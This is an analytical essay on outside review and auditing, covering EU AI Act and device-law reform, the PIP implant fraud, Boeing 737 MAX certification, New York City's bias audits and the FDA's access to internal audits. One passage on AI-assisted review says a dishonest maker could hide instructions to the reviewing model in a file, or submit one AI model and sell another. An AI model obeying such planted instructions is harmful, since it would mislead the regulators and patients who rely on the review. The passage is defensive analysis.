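The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published that December, would change device law and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Very little of the Act would then apply to them directly, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. According to Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, a new article in the device regulation would require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under device law.

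Parliament proposed moving all the product laws during the negotiations on the July amendments, but the final text moved only machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The separate reform of device law kept the question open. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

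Manufacturers want to deal with AI through the device procedure they already know. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, their trade association, MedTech Europe, welcomed Parliament's approach because specialised notified bodies would handle the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. It said that safeguards such as human oversight, data governance and logging would remain intact, and that it did not want simplification to remove them. MedTech Europe (2026) also supports certificates with no expiry date and simpler control of changes.

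The testing bodies object to taking devices out of the AI Act, which they call a "sector exit". The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in September against using the device reform to do this (TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*). After the committee's vote, it said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks and manufacturers pay for them, so both sides have money at stake.

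The AI Act already lets the device's notified body check both sets of requirements in one assessment, which weakens the manufacturers' argument for a single assessor. Their argument against overlapping duties is stronger, though a new clause in the Act deals with part of this problem. It requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which duties it can limit because a product law already gives equal protection.

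Moving devices to Section B need not lower the standard if device law contains equally precise requirements from the first day. For machinery, lawmakers told the Commission to add matching requirements and apply them by 2 August 2028, which is stricter than a duty to take requirements "into account". A similar deadline for devices would address much of the testing bodies' objection to the move, but not their complaint about fewer checks.

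### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file. Between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants by the time the French regulator stopped sales in 2010.

TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and design file. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The purchase records would probably have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

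The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have followed the usual procedure and still missed the fraud, and more announced visits might not have uncovered it either.

The EU responded by tightening the supervision of notified bodies and calling for unannounced audits. Its device law now requires an unannounced audit at least every five years, with tests on samples of the product. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* (July 2026) objects that the Commission's current reform would largely abolish these audits. The association has a commercial interest in more audits, and TÜV Rheinland is a member, but the PIP case supports the objection.

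A maker of AI software could copy PIP's method by submitting one model and selling another. A notified body could guard against this by visiting a hospital without warning the maker and comparing the installed model's digital fingerprint with that of the version it assessed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

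The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing first described MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, as a system that would rarely operate and would move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not.

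Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a wrong command from MCAS and correct it within seconds. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

The table shows what reviewers in the two cases checked and what they left to others.

| Reviewer | What it checked | What it took on trust |
|---|---|---|
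| TÜV Rheinland | PIP's quality system and design file | That the factory used the gel in the file |
| French regulator, before 2010 | Mainly reports of problems with implants | That the notified body's certificate described the implants on sale |
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Most of the certification plans | That pilots would react as Boeing expected |
| FAA certification engineers | Boeing's early description of MCAS | That Boeing would tell them about important changes |
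| Aviation authorities abroad | Selected parts of the design | That the FAA had checked the rest |

Both chains failed partly because the reviewers had approved a description that had never matched the product or no longer did. The Boeing case also involved pressure on the first reviewers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later published, 39% of the responding staff who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

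Congress changed the system in 2020. The FAA now approves the individuals who do delegated work, and the law bars their managers from interfering with it. Manufacturers must disclose important information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must examine assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of critical new features. Congress kept delegation because the FAA does not have enough engineers to do all the work itself. The reforms did not prevent production faults. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts.

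For AI, the simplest precaution is for each reviewer to tell the next exactly which version they examined and what they did not check. An examiner who read that the validators had tested a bank's agent only in English and only before its latest update would know to start with the updated version and other languages.

### Can AI make up for scarce reviewers?

Who reviews what can depend on how many reviewers are available. In 2023 the EU gave device makers several more years to move to its newer device law, partly because there were too few notified bodies to reassess their products in time. The Commission could later require notified bodies to assess AI used for purposes such as credit scoring and recruitment, but under the AI Act it must first consider whether they have the capacity.

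AI could help reviewers get through long files. Yu and colleagues turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules, then used the rules to instruct four language models, which reviewed assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1, judged by how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. But the models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to help the developers, and the researchers concluded that people were still needed to refine the reviews.

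All four models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that a coherent and informative review can still miss the most serious flaw. Researchers could measure how often this happens by planting flaws, as they could for audits by people.

Even an imperfect model could help a reviewer choose what to read. Suppose a file refers to 400 documents, four of which contain a serious flaw, and the reviewer has time for 40. A random selection of 40 would include at least one of the four 34% of the time. A model that flags 70% of flawed documents and 9% of sound ones would flag about 38, few enough to read in the time available. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one flawed document 99% of the time. If the four flaws were of the same kind, and the model either recognised that kind or didn't, it would do so only 70%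 of the time. The reviewer should therefore keep some time for documents the model did not flag.

Makers and reviewers may also use the same tools. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* reports on a conference panel about how notified bodies and manufacturers are using AI. If both use the same language model, it may favour writing like its own, as GPT-4 did. A dishonest maker could also revise the file until the model no longer flagged problems, or hide instructions to the model in the text.

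A notified body could reduce these risks by using a different model from the maker's, keeping the model's exact instructions secret and checking its objections against the original evidence. It should also treat a lack of objections as weak evidence. A model can check whether PIP's file describes the gel consistently, but someone still has to find out what is in the implants.

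## Whether outside review improves the evidence or only the paperwork

The review of PIP's breast implants produced good records even though the implants were defective. How often this happens depends on what firms do when they expect an outsider to check their work.

### Two arguments about how firms respond

Supporters of outside review argue roughly as follows:

1. A firm knows that a sceptical outsider will examine its evidence.
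2. The outsider can recognise weak evidence and make it costly, for example by refusing approval.
3. A fault costs the firm less if its own staff find and fix it early.
4. Therefore, the firm tests earlier, records its failures and fixes them.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument on the other side in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain. It runs roughly like this:

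1. Auditors can seldom observe the work itself, so they examine records and systems of control.
2. Organisations benefit from a good audit result.
3. Better records usually cost less than better work.
4. Therefore, organisations produce what is easy to audit, and the underlying work stays the same.

Power also described a worse outcome, in which staff reshape their work to suit the audit. For example, a validator might run 50 standard tests that fill a template instead of one awkward test that could get the model rejected.

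Both arguments assume firms respond to incentives, but they differ on whether the reviewer can tell better work from better records. Suppose a fault in a credit model costs $200,000 to fix, a reassuring report costs $20,000, and the bank loses $1 million if a reviewer exposes the fault. Fixing the fault is cheaper on average than relying on the report only if the chance of exposure is above 18%.

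*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to three criticisms of Power's 1997 book: that it concentrated on the UK, that it did not explain the mechanism behind the effects it described, and that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable". The third criticism is that Power chose cases in which auditing had already become a ritual, and such cases cannot show how common the problem is. The model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) allows that auditing "may be value-enhancing". The 1997 argument is therefore better read as a description of a risk than as a law.

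### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* offers a test of both arguments, because researchers have studied the audits, the auditors and the enforcement. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a "bias audit" from the past year before using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

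The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US officials who enforce federal discrimination law have long looked more closely at ratios below 0.8, a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

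The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, three ties disqualify an auditor:

- involvement, now or in the past, in using, developing or distributing the tool
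- an employment relationship with the employer, which under the full rule extends to the tool's vendor
- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company

None of these ties clearly covers an auditor who also sells the employer advice on preparing for the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

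### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer has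 no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told the researchers' colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

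Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. Fines for one violation a day for a year would total at most $547,500, so a 2% chance of paying that much has an expected cost of about $11,000. If publishing a low ratio raised the chance of losing a $5 million discrimination suit by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $50,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of the fine exceeded about 9%.

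### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unwelcome figures.

The ratios were often less informative than they looked. In 83% of the audits, auditors did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. If 50 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool had advanced five of them, it would have advanced 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. Using similarly extreme assumptions for the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the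 others, the share fell to 28%.

About one report in six used "test data" instead of real applicants' records, which the rules allow when there are too few records. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants random scores, on which every group will do about equally well no matter how the tool would have treated real people. Other employers posted what appeared to be identical results, probably because the rules let an auditor pool data from several users of a tool. A job seeker could not tell from such an audit how the tool worked at a particular company.

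One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

### What auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who carried out these audits or worked closely with them. Some employers had early audits done in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. That seems hard to reconcile with the ban on employment relationships. Vendors often resisted handing over data, and the law does not require them to share it. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

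The interviews also contain the best evidence for the supporters' argument. One auditor's clients had to put what they knew about a tool into a single document, and they began discussing how they used AI because of the audit. Some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once the early results suggested a problem. Wright and colleagues also heard from an employer that had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. These are real changes in behaviour, but auditors have an interest in describing their work as useful, and nobody measured whether hiring became fairer.

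### Weak audits and weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the results. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they examined the same companies. The staff also phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the DCWP.

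Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so an employer that published nothing was less likely to be checked than one that published a flawed audit.

Better enforcement would solve only some of the problems that these studies found.

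| Finding | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers published an audit | Enforcement, and a definition that lets employers exempt themselves | Define covered tools by what they do, not by how much weight an employer gives them |
| City officials missed most of the potential violations | Enforcement | Reviewers with technical help and a set procedure |
| Some employers withheld audits | Enforcement, and the risk of lawsuits | Require employers to file every audit with the city |
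| Auditors used random scores or incomplete data | The rules for audits | Minimum standards for data |
| Employers may keep a tool with a low ratio | The law itself | A duty to investigate low ratios |

The New York law was a poor test of the supporters' argument, which depends on a reviewer who can recognise weak evidence and impose consequences for it. The city hardly had such a reviewer. In Gujarat, where engineers rechecked the auditors' readings, the plants did reduce their pollution. New York doesn't fit Power's argument neatly either. That argument implies plenty of paperwork, but most employers published none. Firms apparently skip even the paperwork when nobody is likely to ask for it. Power's argument fits the audits with random scores much better, since they contained the required tables but gave readers no information about the tool.

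Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up ways of finding violations without them. Enforcement may still become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale told clients in November to expect more aggressive action from the DCWP, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. But the commissioner's early priorities were hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence on results.

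### When inspectors can read internal audits

Stricter review can weaken the evidence if it discourages staff from writing down what they know. Suppose an internal auditor at the maker of the Disease X program discovers that developers looked at the test data before the final test. Stating this plainly in a report would help managers repeat the test properly, but it would also give an inspector written evidence of a violation. The auditor might instead write that "data controls could be strengthened", which is true but leaves out what happened.

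For decades the FDA dealt with this problem by not routinely reading device makers' internal audit reports. *QMSR Changes and What to Expect*, a guide by the consultancy Global Key Solutions, says the agency wanted companies to be candid and self-critical without fear of an immediate citation. The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, ended that exemption, so inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management review records, as an FDA official confirmed in RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*.

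An older FDA policy guide told inspectors not to review or copy such reports in routine inspections. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) points out that the guide was still on the agency's website as current the day after the rule took effect. Inspectors may also look at records from before February, according to FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026). If that includes internal audits, an inspector may read what people wrote frankly in 2024 because they expected privacy. Staff who see this happen could reasonably doubt any later promise of confidentiality.

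The FDA defended the change by arguing that inspectors need to read a company's internal audits to tell whether it looks for its own faults and acts on those it finds. Manufacturers that sell in Europe generally already show these reports to their notified bodies.

Bank examiners read internal audits too, but what they learn mostly stays confidential. A bank can give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against other parties. An internal auditor therefore has little reason to fear that a frank report will reach a newspaper or a customer's lawyer through the examiner, though the examiner may still use it to criticise the bank. IntuitionLabs' *FDA QMSR* (2026) notes that protections against public disclosure also remain at the FDA. However, the agency publishes many of its warning letters, which can describe what inspectors found.

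### Has candour changed?

No published study appears to have measured whether device makers' internal audits became less frank after February. The FDA official's list of the most common problems inspectors found in the first inspections is led by risk management and outsourcing. It covers only about ten weeks and doesn't show what staff left out of their audits.

Firms in New York appear to manage what outsiders can read. Some employers withheld audits, and DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits. A company that does this may learn more about its tool, but a regulator may never see the most candid account of the tool's faults. This evidence concerns publication and lawsuits, though, and staff may react differently to an inspector who keeps reports confidential.

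Less candour from internal auditors would not necessarily make devices worse. Suppose auditors record 100 faults a year when their reports are private, and managers fix 70. If inspectors can read the reports, auditors might record only 80 clearly, but managers might take those more seriously. The company would be better off if managers fixed more than 70 of the 80.

Researchers could use the FDA's rule to test whether outside review makes internal auditors less candid. In February, inspectors gained access to internal audit reports at makers that sell only in the United States, while makers certified in Europe mostly did not gain a new outside reader. If internal auditors at the US-only makers began to report fewer serious faults or describe them more vaguely, and auditors at the European-certified makers did not, fear of inspectors would be a likely reason. The researchers would also need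 to compare complaints and recalls, because a company that had improved would report fewer faults too. The FDA would probably have to collect the reports, and companies might write even more carefully if they knew about the study.

### Ways to keep records honest

One remedy is to protect people who report their own mistakes. American pilots can send a confidential report to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation reported within ten days. Wright and colleagues note that New York offers employers no safe harbour. The city could add one, so that a published low ratio could not count against an employer that promptly fixed the tool. The rule should protect the report but not the underlying facts, so that an applicant whom the tool had unlawfully rejected could still try to prove it.

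Regulators can also gather evidence that doesn't depend on how firms word their audit reports. The city could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, it would need about 390 applications from each group. A single employer might well notice 780 similar applications, so the city would do better to spread them across employers that use the same tool.

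The city could also check outcomes by comparing employers' actual hiring across groups, regardless of their audit results. However, small employers hire too few people for a reliable comparison, and a gap in hiring might come from an interviewer rather than the tool. Firms can also learn to satisfy an outcome measure. If the city looked only at who reached the interview stage, an employer could raise its ratio by interviewing people it did not intend to hire.

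Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Such penalties address outright lies, but not vague statements such as "data controls could be strengthened", and a heavy penalty might encourage more of these. A regulator can make vagueness harder by asking for specific facts, such as how many tests failed and when developers first saw the test data.

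The penalty should also depend on whether the firm recorded the fault itself. If a recorded fault costs a firm $50,000 and a hidden one costs $1 million when an inspector finds it, recording faults is cheaper on average as long as inspectors find more than one in 20 of the hidden ones. If both cost $1 million, hiding the fault is cheaper on average unless inspectors are certain to find it.
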